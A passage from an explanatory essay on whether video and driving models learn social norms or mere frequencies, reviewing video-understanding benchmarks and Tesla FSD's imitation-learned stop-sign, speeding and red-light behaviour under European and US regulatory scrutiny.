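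When participants heard that the conduct was common, they raised their estimates of how much others approved of it by 0.81 standard deviations, a large effect. When they heard that it was uncommon, they lowered their estimates by only 0.16 standard deviations. Hearing that the conduct was common did not significantly change how moral they themselves thought it was, and hearing that it was uncommon lowered their moral ratings by only 0.08 standard deviations.

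Participants also adjusted their estimates of others' approval more for conventions and fairness than for harmful acts. But hearing that a harmful act was common still raised their estimates of how much others approved of it.

Inferring approval from frequency often works in daily life, but it goes wrong when the frequency comes from skewed footage. Someone who took prank compilations as a sample of daily life might overestimate how much other people approve of pranks, even if their own dislike of pranks didn't change. Deutchman and colleagues gave participants numbers rather than video, so the size of this effect among viewers is unknown. Their participants also already held moral views, which a model learning only from footage would lack.

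Young children go further and infer rules from almost no evidence. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016) reports that three-year-olds who saw an adult do something once often concluded that everybody should do it that way, even though the adult had said and done nothing to suggest a rule. Some objected when another person did it differently. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) suggest that children who enforce norms on others in this way may be identifying with their culture's norms beyond their own interests. Inferring rules this quickly could help children learn real ones early, but it could also lead them to mistake a single prank for a custom.

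Wynn and colleagues distinguish children's copying of unnecessary actions from what their language models did. Children copy these actions because they take them for norms, and they copy less when there is another explanation or when copying has drawbacks. Children can also find out that they were wrong about a norm. A girl who tells her brother that he is stacking his blocks incorrectly will probably hear from a parent that he can stack them however he likes. Predictive training corrects a mistaken belief about a rule only if the belief makes the model worse at predicting the footage.

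## What tests of video models show about mishaps and norms

Noticing that something went wrong, noticing that it is unusual, and judging that it isn't allowed are three different things. If a waiter trips over a dog and drops a tray, something has gone wrong, but he hasn't broken a rule. A man calmly eating a coworker's lunch moves like anyone else eating lunch, so a viewer who doesn't know whose lunch it is will notice nothing wrong. Tests on fail videos mostly involve cases like the waiter's.

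### Finding the moment when an action fails

For *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video* (2019), Epstein, Chen and Vondrick cut YouTube fail compilations into 20,338 clips totaling more than 50 hours. They wanted footage of failure because people in other research datasets are usually competent, so models trained on those datasets get mostly examples of success.

Paid workers marked the moment in a clip when the action started to become unintentional, for example when somebody jumping off a raft trips. Three workers marked each clip, and their answers typically varied by about half a second.

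The team then looked for ways to learn about failure from unlabeled video. Their best method trained a network to guess a clip's playback speed, which they varied by sampling clips at 4, 8, 16 or 30 frames per second. To do this well, the network has to learn roughly how long ordinary movements take, which also helps it distinguish a person sitting down from a person falling into a chair.

The researchers used labels only after training the network. They kept the network fixed and trained a simple classifier on top of it to sort one-second windows into intentional action, unintentional action and the transition between them. They also used the classifier to find the moment of failure in a whole clip.

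*Self-supervised Learning for Unintentional Action Prediction* (Zatsarynna, Abu Farha and Gall, 2022) improved on this with two other training tasks that need no labels. The network learned to represent neighboring moments of a video as similar and distant ones as different, and to tell which of two moments came first. The table compares its results with those of a network trained on Kinetics, a set of clips that people labeled with the action shown.

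| Method | Sorts windows correctly | Finds the failure within 1 second | Finds it within 0.25 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 33.3% | 25.9% | 6.8% |
| Always guessing the middle of the clip | – | 53.1% | 21.0% |
| Playback speed | 53.4% | 65.3% | 36.6% |
| Kinetics action labels | 53.6% | 69.2% | 37.8% |
| Similarity and order | 60.9% | 70.5% | 41.3% |
| People | – | 88.0% | 62.1% |

Unlabeled video therefore contains a good deal of information about mishaps. But its advantage over action labels disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on the failure labels. Zatsarynna's network then classified 61.9% of windows correctly, compared with 64.0% for the network trained on Kinetics.

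Some of the success may also come from how people edit fail compilations. Guessing the middle of the clip works more than half the time because editors tend to leave a few seconds on either side of the fall. The order task, which contributed most to the result and reached 60.0% on its own, probably benefits from the editing too. In a fail clip, people do what they intend at the start and have failed by the end, so a network that can tell late from early can partly tell failure from success. That skill would not help it detect failure in a video of somebody washing dishes. Zatsarynna and colleagues warn that fail compilations favor particular actions and scenes, and that failures tend to come at particular points in the clips.

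Even a perfect score would measure intention, which is different from approval. A perfect detector would call it intentional when a prankster snatches an ice cream or a passer-by pulls a stranger out of a river. It would call a slip on an icy step unintentional, along with a driver's failure to notice a red light, though only the driver broke a rule.

Intention affects blame. People usually forgive a man who steps on their foot by accident, but may not if he did it on purpose. A system that judges conduct could use a detector like this one, but it would still need a way to determine that stepping on people's feet is wrong.

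### Surprise has no sign

Ravi, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *SPIKE-RL*, returned to the same footage with a video-language model. At each point in a clip, the model writes several guesses about what will happen next and assigns each a probability. It then sees a new frame and revises the probabilities. The surprise is the size of the revision:

S = Σ P_after(b) × log( P_after(b) / P_before(b) )

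where b runs over the guesses. Suppose the model gives a skateboarder a 90% chance of landing a jump and a 10% chance of falling, and the next frame changes these to 20% and 80%. The surprise is then 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.1), or about 1.36.

Now suppose the model has learned from fail videos to expect a fall with 90% probability. If the next frame makes a clean landing 80% likely, the surprise is again 1.36. The formula measures how much expectations changed, regardless of whether the change was for better or worse. The method also worked on FunQA, a collection of humorous and creative videos with pleasant surprises, even though the surprising part of the method's training data came from fail videos.

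On the Oops! clips, the moment the model identified as most surprising fell within a quarter of a second of the marked failure 62.9% of the time, slightly more often than people's marks did. Allowing a full second raised the model's score only to 69.1%, compared with 88.0% for people. When the model missed, it was often off by more than a second, while people who disagreed about the moment were usually still close. An untuned version of the same model, asked directly whether each frame was surprising, scored 6.6% at a quarter of a second, so much of the improvement came from how the researchers used the model.

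Ravi and colleagues also tested 48 clips from the comedy show *Mr. Bean*, using the soundtrack's laughter to mark the surprises. This is a sensible way to find surprising moments easily, but the audience laughs whether Mr. Bean has an accident or does something rude.

*Black Swan* (2024) tested whether models can explain surprises. It took 1,655 of the Oops! test videos, including accidents and pranks, and split each into the parts before, during and after the event. In one task, a model saw the beginning and the end and chose among three accounts of the middle. The best model, GPT-4o, got 65.1% right, while people got 90.0%. In another, the model saw the whole video and had to confirm or reject a guess someone had made earlier. GPT-4o got 60.1% right, and people got 92.0%. Current models may do much better.

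Revising a guess about what happened can change who is to blame. *Black Swan* gives the example of two damaged cars at an intersection. A viewer might first suppose that one driver ran a red light, then notice that the traffic lights had malfunctioned. A model that can't make this revision would wrongly identify the driver as at fault. Making the revision only requires working out what happened, so a model could describe the malfunction accurately without having learned that drivers should stop at red lights.

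### When unusual means suspicious

Security software often treats unusual events as suspicious. In *video anomaly detection*, developers commonly train a model on footage in which nothing notable happens, then raise an alert whenever new footage is hard for the model to predict. In terms of probability, the anomaly score of an event is

A = −log p(event | scene)

so an event that the model considers rare gets a high score.

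Flagging unusual events can work well for a fixed camera above a railway platform. The camera records everyone who passes, interesting or not, so events appear in the footage about as often as they happen. The view hardly changes, so a person on the tracks stands out. The software also only has to find events worth a look, because alerts normally go to a guard who checks the screen and decides whether anything is wrong.

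Without the guard, the software would make mistakes even on the platform. It might flag a brass band or the first passenger in a wheelchair. If half of all cyclists ride along the platform despite a ban, it would learn that cycling there is normal and never flag it.

On web compilations, the ranking can turn upside down. In the earlier example of 1,000 clips from shop counters, 54.4% showed a violation such as cutting the line, although only 1% of real customers commit one. A model that can't tell fail compilations from routine recordings would assign these scores:

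| | Score for a violation | Score for orderly conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the web clips | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Model with real-life frequencies | 4.61 | 0.01 |

The first model gives a higher suspicion score to the customer who waits her turn than to the one who cuts in line. Any alert threshold low enough to flag the customer who cuts will therefore also flag the one who waits.

Developers can avoid the problem by writing the rules down. They might give a video-language model the sentence "No cycling on the platform" and have it check each clip for a breach. The rule stays the same whether one cyclist in a thousand breaks it or half of them do. The model still has to recognize cycling, and developers have to think of the rule and its exceptions, such as a police officer on a bicycle.

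Li and colleagues gave AI agents simulated errands, and the results suggest roughly how much it helps to know the local norm. A language model that knew the norm from the start completed its errands without breaking it in 90.7% of attempts. The rate was 55.3% for the best newcomer that had to discover the norm and 88.0% for people.

The same experiment shows that an agent's competence at a task is a poor indicator of whether it follows norms. Claude Opus 5 completed its errands in 95.7% of attempts when norm violations weren't counted. A simple planner that ignored norms completed every errand but never complied with the norms.

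### Choosing what someone should do next

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested judgments about conduct more directly, using 1,853 multiple-choice questions about 1,077 first-person videos from Ego4D. Each question lists several things the camera wearer could do next, and the model has to choose the most appropriate one and the best reason for it.

In one video, a person's boot is stuck in the mud. The camera wearer could step into the mud to help, stay back and offer encouragement, take another route, or move to dry ground and let the person hold on while pulling the boot free. The last answer is correct because it helps the person without getting the camera wearer stuck too.

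The researchers produced the answers in three steps:

1. A model proposed an action and a reason that suited the video, plus three alternatives that would suit a slightly different situation.
2. Language models removed options that made no sense, and the researchers dropped questions that a model could answer without the video.
3. Two people checked each question, corrected the answer where necessary and marked every option they considered sensible. The researchers settled disagreements.

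This process eliminated 58.3% of the initial samples. Three more people checked a subset of 200 questions, known as the verified split.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose both the right action and the right reason 53.9% of the time, and 64.7% of the time on the verified split. People scored 92.4%. After reading the models' written reasoning on 100 questions, the researchers attributed more than 70% of the errors to poor reasoning about norms and less than 25% to misperceiving the scene. The rest included refusals to answer. Some models chose actions that weren't sensible in the situation. Others recognized the relevant norms but prioritized the wrong one, which accounted for a larger share of errors among better models. These shares are approximate because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

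A wrong answer in this test usually doesn't violate a norm. For example, staying back from the stuck hiker is permitted, though less helpful than offering support. The scores could therefore understate how well the models avoid forbidden conduct.

A separate part of the test comes closer to measuring judgments about what is permitted. The model has to list every sensible option and is scored on how much its list overlaps with the one people made. GPT-4o scored 59.6 with the video and 55.9 without it, while people scored 85.1. The video added less than four points, so GPT-4o mostly relied on the wording of the options.

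Text also mattered a lot in the main task. Using only written descriptions of the scenes, the model o3-mini answered 41.5% of the questions correctly, slightly more than the 39.8% GPT-4o achieved with the videos. *EgoNormia* can't show what video alone teaches about norms, because every model it tested had learned from a great deal of text. Rezaei and colleagues also note that the models got no sound, that all the annotators were from the United States, and that all the footage came from Ego4D.

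Small models have scored somewhat higher more recently. *Act2See* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to retrieve or generate extra frames while reasoning about a video. The model scored 51.3% on the verified split, above GPT-4o's 45.5% but below Gemini 2.5 Pro's score.

### Copying whoever is in the picture

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *EgoGapBench* that a small change to the *EgoNormia* questions could halve a model's score. They took 543 questions in which someone besides the camera wearer was present and replaced the option "none of the above" with an action from the same video. Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 66.9% to 32.4%, and it chose the added action in 51.6% of cases. When the added action came from another video chosen at random, the model chose it only 9.8% of the time and scored 62.6%. The high rate of choosing the added action therefore depended on that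 action coming from the same video.

The researchers were studying whether a model can keep its own position apart from other people's. Failing to do so looks a lot like mistaking what people do for what one ought to do, but it is a different error. In their test, for example, a model sees a baseball game from behind home plate, where the umpire stands, and has to choose its next action. Holding the bat ready is acceptable for the batter but wrong for the umpire, because somebody else is already batting.

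The strongest model tested, GPT-5.4, answered 66.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 94.5% for a human annotator. It was right 94.3% of the time when the correct response was passive, such as watching, but only 50.9% of the time when it had to act. The bias toward other people's actions was weaker in more capable models.

Additional training on first-person video lowered five open models' average score on Jung and colleagues' test from 29.9% to 18.2%, while their understanding of first-person scenes hardly changed. Jung and colleagues suggest that such footage lets a model identify the camera wearer's action from visible hands and tools, which were absent from the test. Replacing YouTube clips with footage from head-mounted cameras therefore wouldn't necessarily teach a robot which actions are its own to take.

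### Pairs that differ in one detail

A model tested on single scenes might label any picture of a funeral "respectful" and be right most of the time. *NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) makes such shortcuts harder to use by testing models on 3,272 pairs of still images that differ only in the conduct or detail that matters. In one pair, a guest in Japan gives a plate decorated with four fish in one image and three in the other. Four is offensive because the Japanese word for it sounds like the word for death, while three has no special meaning.

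Each model labeled the behavior in each image as following a norm of the country, violating one or neutral, and got credit only if it labeled both images in a pair correctly. Random guessing would get about 11% of pairs right. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, got 25.3% right, and GPT-5.2 got 22.7%.

When the researchers replaced the images with written descriptions, GPT-5.2's score doubled to 45.3%. Even the best score with descriptions was below 50%, so they conclude that reasoning about norms is the biggest obstacle. But the doubling suggests that finding the relevant detail in a picture is also a large part of the problem.

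Yerukola and colleagues had people from each country check the pairs, which makes the labels more trustworthy than labels from a single set of annotators. The team had trouble finding suitable photographs on the web, so only 7.2% of the pairs came from real photographs, and the team generated or edited the rest. Researchers who want matched videos of conduct will probably have to film or generate most of them.

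Other tests supply language along with video. *VideoNorms* (2025) uses short clips from American and Chinese television shows. In one task, a model gets the clip, a transcript and a category of norm, and must state the norm the behavior reflects, such as greeting a new business contact with a brief handshake. *NoRA* (2026) uses first-person video and scores whether a proposed action is reasonable and whether the model can connect it to visible facts. Both tests are useful for judging video-language models, but neither can isolate what a model learned from footage.

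### An experiment that crosses frequency with approval

A direct test would use a model trained on pictures alone, such as V-JEPA 2, and clips in which common conduct is as likely to be forbidden as rare conduct. For a pedestrian crossing, the clips might look like this:

| | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Common in the training footage** | A woman walks across on a green signal | A woman walks across on a red signal |
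| **Rare in the training footage** | A woman hops across on a green signal | A woman hops across on a red signal |

The same woman would cross the same street in all four clips. Researchers could run the test as follows:

1. They make such sets for several dozen rules, covering matters like property, parking and waiting in line as well as traffic. People who live under each rule confirm what it permits.
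2. They count how often each kind of conduct appears in a sample of the model's training footage, and replace any clip that is in the wrong row.
3. They end every clip before anybody reacts, so that a horn or an angry face can't give away the answer.
4. They leave the video model unchanged and train a simple classifier on its internal activations to separate permitted from forbidden conduct, using half of the rules.
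5. They test the classifier on the other half.

Testing on new rules matters because a classifier trained only on crossings could learn to detect red lights instead of rule-breaking. Detecting red lights wouldn't help it recognize that a man who takes a coworker's lunch is breaking a rule.

Testing every combination of frequency and approval matters even more. Suppose the classifier learned only to label common conduct permitted and rare conduct forbidden. On a test with equal numbers of clips of walking on green, hopping on green, walking on red and hopping on red, it would score 50%, because it would label hopping on green forbidden and walking on red permitted. On an ordinary test where 90% of the permitted clips show common conduct and 90% of the forbidden clips show rare conduct, it would score 90% and appear to have learned norms.

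A score well above 50% on new rules would be good evidence that predictive training had produced something related to permission. The classifier would need norm labels to find it, but perhaps only a few. A score near 50% would be harder to interpret, because the model might not represent the signal's color. The researchers should check whether a second classifier can read details like the color from the same activations. They could also run the test on a video-language model to see how much text adds.

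A video generator needs a different test, since a model can represent a rule and still produce violations. Researchers could give the generator an opening frame of a pedestrian waiting at a red signal, generate 1,000 continuations and count how many show the person crossing before the light changes. If 13% did, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, small enough to usefully compare that rate with the rates in the training footage and at real crossings. Any written prompt would have to leave out the signal and the pedestrian's behavior.

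Researchers could also use simulated streets to control the training footage. They might train four small generators, one for each combination of two crossing rates (1% or 50% of pedestrians cross on red) and two objection rates (bystanders object to 2% or 30% of those crossings). If the mathematics of the prediction loss is a good guide, pedestrians in the generated videos should cross on red about as often as those in the footage, however often bystanders object. If more objections led to fewer crossings in the generated videos while the crossing rate in the footage stayed the same, the loss alone would not explain the effect of disapproval.

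## Driving systems trained on ordinary human driving

Recordings of ordinary driving already come close to the simulated-street experiment. A car with built-in cameras can film a whole trip, and nobody picks out the exciting parts for an audience. A driver who rolls through a stop sign is therefore about as likely to end up in a carmaker's training data as one who stops. If a policy trained on that data still breaks the law, the upload filter can't be the reason.

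The best-documented case is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Tesla's *Article 39*, evidence the company prepared for European regulators, describes the core of FSD as a neural network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans".

Tesla trains on footage it collects from customers' cars and hired drivers rather than on internet video. Unlike the crash clips and long drives that researchers take from YouTube, this footage can include a record of how the driver steered and braked, so nobody has to infer those actions from the picture. The case is therefore of little use for understanding pranks and stunts, but it shows what can go wrong without an upload filter.

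Tesla still chooses what to train on. The company says its clips include critical situations that most drivers never encounter, and it must have searched for those, because a random sample would contain almost none. Tesla owners may also drive differently from other drivers. But neither Tesla's selection of clips nor its owners' driving habits would obviously make complete stops much rarer in the footage than on the road.

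### The stop-sign figure

In August 2023, Tesla CEO Elon Musk livestreamed a drive through Palo Alto in a car running version 12 of the company's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. Version 11 had contained more than 300,000 lines of code, including explicit instructions for situations such as roundabouts. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports Musk as saying that version 12 had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. It had learned to drive from videos of people driving.

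That was a problem at stop signs, because people mostly roll through them. Elluswamy said that only 0.5% of people stop, according to data Tesla had analyzed. Musk said the company had specially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. Even so, at one intersection during the drive, the car slowed but rolled over the painted marker without stopping.

Tesla had plenty of evidence about how people behave at stop signs, but by Musk's account it showed that they usually don't stop completely. The requirement that cars do so came from the regulators.

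Reports differ on what the 0.5% figure refers to. In Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo*, Musk says that barely 5% of drivers slow to a speed of zero, and his companion corrects him, saying that 0.5% do so "at all stop signs". If that means drivers who stop completely every time, the figure is compatible with drivers stopping lawfully at many signs. For example, a driver who stops completely at 59% of stop signs, independently each time, has about a 0.5% chance (0.59¹⁰) of doing so at ten signs in a row.

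Roadside observers, who count the share of cars that stop at one particular sign, have usually found far more complete stops than 0.5%, with big differences between intersections. Their counts don't necessarily contradict Tesla's figure, since they may measure something different. An observer might also count a car creeping forward at 1 km/h as stopped, while the car's own sensors would register the movement.

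The two readings have very different consequences for a policy that imitates drivers:

| | 0.5% of stops are complete | 59% of stops are complete |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that samples its actions | Stops completely once in 200 signs | Stops completely at 59% of signs |
| A policy that always takes the most likely action | Never stops completely | Always stops completely |
| Extra weight that complete stops need in training to reach 99% | About 19,700 times | About 69 times |

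The last row uses the odds formula. If 0.5% of stops are complete, the odds of a complete stop are 1 to 199, and raising them to 99 to 1 means multiplying them by 99 × 199.

Tesla evidently found that imitation alone didn't produce lawful stops, which fits the left column better but doesn't rule out the right one. Speed is continuous, so a policy can also produce an intermediate speed. If 59% of drivers stop and the rest roll through at 6 km/h, a policy that drove at the average speed would roll illegally through every sign at about 2.5 km/h, even though most drivers obeyed the law.

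Stop signs were still comparatively hard for FSD in 2025. Tesla tested it on fixed routes in six European cities, with a trained driver who stepped in to keep the car safe or prevent a traffic violation. The driver stepped in at 191 of 2,707 stop signs, a pass rate of 92.9%. The rate was 99.7% at crosswalks and 100% for giving way to trams. Only avoiding bus lanes had a lower rate than stop signs, at 92.8%. Tesla counted no safety-critical events in any of these tests.

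One possible explanation is that FSD does best where drivers' habits agree with the law. Hardly anyone pulls out in front of a tram, but many drivers roll through stop signs or cut into an empty bus lane. Highway exits don't fit this pattern, though. FSD passed only 94.1% of them, and people don't habitually miss their exits, so some maneuvers may be harder than others.

### Grading drivers like an Uber passenger

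Tesla selected which examples of its customers' driving to copy, according to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), which the blogger Greenspun quotes. Human labelers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, watched videos from customers' cars and graded the driving. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". A Tesla employee named Shroff said the system would be better than an average driver because the team only used data from people who had handled a situation well.

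The network didn't work well until it had trained on at least a million such clips, and it became very good after about a million and a half.

These grades are human judgments about conduct, so the system didn't learn from prediction alone. But passengers can approve of driving that breaks the law. They give five stars for a smooth, prompt and courteous ride. Few would notice whether the car stopped completely at an empty intersection or only slowed to 3 km/h, and some would be annoyed by a driver who kept strictly to the speed limit while everyone else passed.

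If the graders passed complete and rolling stops equally often, the share of complete stops in the training data would not have changed. It isn't clear how they treated rolling stops. But grading was under way by early 2023, and if it had already removed rolling stops from the data, Tesla would hardly have needed special training for stop signs by August.

Tesla also pays trained operators to drive manually and produce high-quality examples, which it calls "golden manual" data collection. In Europe, these operators have driven nearly 2 million miles, about twice the distance that its test drivers there have covered with FSD switched on. Like the household videos that Sigurdsson's team commissioned, this footage can show conduct that is rare in ordinary recordings. For example, operators told to stop completely will provide footage of complete stops even if few customers make them.

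### A rolling stop that engineers programmed

An earlier episode, easy to confuse with this one, involved behavior that engineers had written into the software as a feature. In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because FSD could roll through intersections with stop signs in every direction. The car could do so at up to 5.6 miles per hour if it detected no other road users nearby and certain other conditions held. After talks with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Tesla disabled the feature with a software update.

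The recall is evidence of what the regulator would tolerate, and it may help explain why regulators insisted on complete stops a year later. It isn't evidence that a network picked up a bad habit from people. The engineers may have had human habits in mind when they designed the feature, but Tesla chose to include it and could delete it. Version 12 had no such feature, so Tesla had to change the training to change what the car did at stop signs.

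A bystander couldn't have told the two kinds of rolling stop apart. Most reports of FSD breaking traffic rules, including those about speed, are ambiguous in the same way.

### Asking to keep up with traffic

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system doesn't comply with the United Nations regulation on driver-assistance systems, so the company asked for five exemptions. In 2026, European governments had to decide on one that would let the car, in certain cases, drive at the appropriate speed for the surrounding traffic "even when this exceeds the detected speed limit".

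To support this request, Tesla randomly selected 708 moments from its European test drives. In each, the software had raised its maximum speed above the limit it had detected, the car was exceeding that limit, and at least one other vehicle was traveling the same way, ahead or behind. Tesla then compared the car's speed with the median speed of the surrounding vehicles. It excluded moments when the car or the traffic was moving at less than 25 km/h, which left 680. In 668 of them, or 98%, the car was driving at or below the median. In the other 12, it was slightly faster than the median but never faster than the fastest vehicle nearby.

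Comparing a driving system with the median driver is an argument from frequency, because the median is a descriptive norm. If all the traffic on a 50 km/h road is doing 65, a Tesla doing 64 counts as a success, whether or not anyone permits driving at 65.

Tesla does have a safety rationale for the function, which it describes as a correction for wrongly determined speed limits. A car that misreads a sign and drives at 50 km/h on a 90 km/h road is a hazard to the traffic behind it. Other drivers usually know the real limit, so their speed is evidence of the mistake. The result also suggests some restraint, since the Tesla was above the median speed in only 2% of the samples, while ordinary drivers are above it about half of the time.

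But the study doesn't separate corrected mistakes from ordinary speeding:

| | Real limit | Limit the car detects | Traffic | Tesla | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread sign | 90 km/h | 50 km/h | 88 km/h | 87 km/h | Yes |
| Everybody speeds | 50 km/h | 50 km/h | 62 km/h | 61 km/h | No |

Both cases would count toward the 98%. Someone would have to look up the posted limit at each of the 680 places to tell them apart. If nearly all of the samples were misread signs, Tesla's argument would be strong, but it would no longer be an argument for speeding.

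Tesla chose only samples in which the car was exceeding the detected limit, so they can't show how often it does so. They also can't always show why the car stayed at or below the median, since a car stuck behind another vehicle can't go faster than that vehicle for long.

### Who chooses the extra speed

Tesla's FSD can exceed the speed limit because the driver told it to or because the software set a higher speed. In European cars, these are separate settings. *Speed Offset* lets the driver pick a margin above the limit, while *Contextual Max Speed* adjusts the speed to the flow of traffic, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal (2026). Tesla's speed exemption appears to concern the contextual setting.

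If a driver sets a margin of 10% and the car uses it, the car is following an instruction, so the extra speed is not evidence of what the network learned from other people. With the contextual setting, other drivers' conduct does influence the speed, although Tesla may have programmed part of that response rather than having the network learn it all.

In the United States, a video of a speeding Tesla doesn't show how much of the excess speed its driver asked for. A columnist for Electrek complains that version 14 of FSD replaced the speed offset that drivers set themselves with fixed profiles, which range from Sloth to Mad Max. According to Tesla's release notes, quoted in The Autopian, the system determines the speed from a mix of the profile, the speed limit and the surrounding traffic.

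The Swedish Transport Administration objected to speeding from either source. In an April 30 letter to the EU committee responsible for the decision, it said that letting automated systems systematically exceed speed limits could undermine both the law and the safety benefits of automation. It recommended a vote against FSD unless Tesla removed the system's ability to speed.

In September, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, published a position paper on both settings. In the accompanying press release, *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), ETSC called on the European Commission and member states to reject both. It had already written to transport ministers in June that the system "by design" lets drivers set it to help them exceed the limit.

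The countries that approved FSD mostly said that the driver is responsible. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, which approved the system in April after more than 18 months of testing, stresses that a car with FSD is not self-driving and that the driver must always remain in control. Danish officials said drivers are also responsible for keeping to speed limits. An Estonian official called speeding a continuing concern but cited the driver's responsibility as the reason for approving the system.

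This reply settles who pays the fine, but it doesn't make the speed lawful, and none of these officials said it did. If anything, it is an admission that the car's choice of speed may need correcting, and it makes a person responsible for correcting it.

Drivers may disagree with officials. The Electrek columnist writes that nobody wants a robot doing exactly 50 in a 50 zone while other traffic flows at 60. Many drivers would probably agree, but people who live along the road are also part of the community and may well side with the law. A network trained only on footage shot from inside cars would have much less evidence of what those residents think.

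### A test in Brussels

In July 2026, the Belgian group johanna.be, which campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, drove a Tesla Model 3 with FSD for about 400 km over three days, mainly to see how it behaved in low-speed zones. Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* reports that the group set the speed offset to zero and turned off the contextual setting, so any speeding didn't come from a margin the driver had chosen or from the function that matches traffic speed.

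The car exceeded the speed limit on 16 of 29 stretches of 30 km/h road in Brussels. On those 16, its top speed averaged 44 km/h. It also exceeded the limit in 5 of 12 residential zones with a 20 km/h limit.

Tesla's argument about keeping up with traffic is weakest on such streets. Driving too slowly is dangerous because of the difference in speed between vehicles, but the danger to a pedestrian depends on the car's own speed. johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) cites the World Health Organization for the estimate that a pedestrian hit at 44 km/h is nearly six times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h.

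The network's speeding may have come mostly from bad information about the road rather than from copying people, who often drive too fast in 30 km/h zones. The car's screen showed too high a limit on about 90% of the stretches. In some cases, it briefly showed the 30 km/h sign and then went back to 50. If the system is working from a limit of 50, driving at 44 keeps it within that limit.

If Tesla corrected the speed limits in the software and the car then kept to 30, that would mean the wrong limits had caused the speeding. If it still drove at 44, learned habit would be the better explanation. The existing test can't show which explanation is right, because the car displayed the right limit on only about three of the 29 stretches. It also covered one car, one software version and a selection of Belgian roads, as Carscoops points out, so it doesn't show how often FSD speeds in general.

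The wrong display also weakens the argument that the driver is responsible. A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry said the driver "remains 100% responsible" and must be ready to step in, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). That is still the law, but a driver who misses the sign and trusts the screen has no reason to step in at 44 km/h. Johanna.be compares the display to a passenger who keeps assuring the driver that the limit is 50.

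On Belgian cycle streets, where drivers may not overtake cyclists, the car repeatedly tried to overtake them, and the human supervisor stopped several of the attempts. Passing a bicycle is common and legal on most other streets, so a policy trained on driving from many places would tend to pass unless it recognized the cycle street and had learned the local rule. The group found that FSD didn't recognize these streets properly, and here too that failure could account for the whole problem.

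Johanna.be also found that the car was generally cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, and often gave way to them. This fits Tesla's own high pass rates at crosswalks. Most drivers brake for a person in front of the car, so imitating them in that situation also means following the law.

### The smaller margin and the pending vote

*Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that on November 3 the Dutch authority approved a change, requested by Tesla, that reduced how far the system can exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%. The system's highest permitted speed fell from 75 to 55 km/h on roads with a 50 km/h limit, and from 45 to 33 km/h in 30 km/h zones.

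Afonso describes this as a cap on how far the software can exceed speed limits. A December 4 Reuters report describes it as a cut in the maximum speed offset, the margin drivers set themselves. It is therefore not entirely clear whether the cap also applies when the software raises its own maximum to match traffic.

A cap of this kind limits the influence of other drivers without changing what the network learned from them. If everyone on a 50 km/h road does 65, a car under the cap would go no faster than 55, however strongly its training favored 65. But the cap depends on the car knowing the speed limit. A car that mistakes a 30 km/h zone for a 50 km/h zone could drive at 55 there without exceeding its cap.

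The EU had not voted on the system as of December 4, 2026. A vote had been possible in October, but The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported in late November that the relevant meeting would be on December 15. Approval requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A rejection would invalidate the approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have already given.

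France at first opposed the system over speed and driver monitoring but now plans to vote for it, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Before France changed its position, Tesla had cut the speed margin, tightened its monitoring of drivers and renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving. Within a few months, the governments' objections had changed what the car may do, although drivers on European roads presumably sped as much as before.

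### Red lights

In October 2025, the US regulator NHTSA opened an investigation covering almost 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using FSD had committed a more serious violation, running red lights (ETSC, *US Tesla Full Self-Driving probe should be a wake-up call for Europe*). The investigation was still open in June 2026, when ETSC raised it in its letter to ministers.

The reports are evidence of what the cars did, which is enough reason for a safety regulator to act, but they are poor evidence of why the cars did it. Drivers do run red lights, so a network could have learned this from them, but it could also have missed the light, read the signal for the wrong lane or followed the car in front. During Musk's 2023 demonstration, the car nearly ran a red light before he stepped in, and Kothari thought the system seemed confused.

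The scope of the investigation makes the cause even harder to identify. NHTSA asked Tesla for information on all versions of FSD, including older ones in which engineers had written out much of the driving behavior and newer ones that learned it from examples. A total for all versions would mix programming errors with whatever the network learned from people.

The type of violation could be a better clue to the cause. People who run red lights mostly do so in the first second or two after the light changes, because they were too close to stop comfortably or didn't want to wait. They seldom stop, wait and then drive off while the light is still red. A policy that had learned the human habit should mostly run lights that have just changed, at roughly the human rate. If many of the cars had pulled away from a standstill during a red light, a misread signal would be the more likely cause. To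 check, investigators would need the time since the light changed in each incident and a comparable count for human drivers at the same intersections.

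## Adding approval by selection, marking and reward

When footage contains too little evidence of what people approve of, developers can add that evidence. They can train only on approved conduct, train on everything but mark which conduct is approved, or let the system act and reward it for acting acceptably. Each method needs a person, rule or program to judge conduct.

### Keeping only approved conduct

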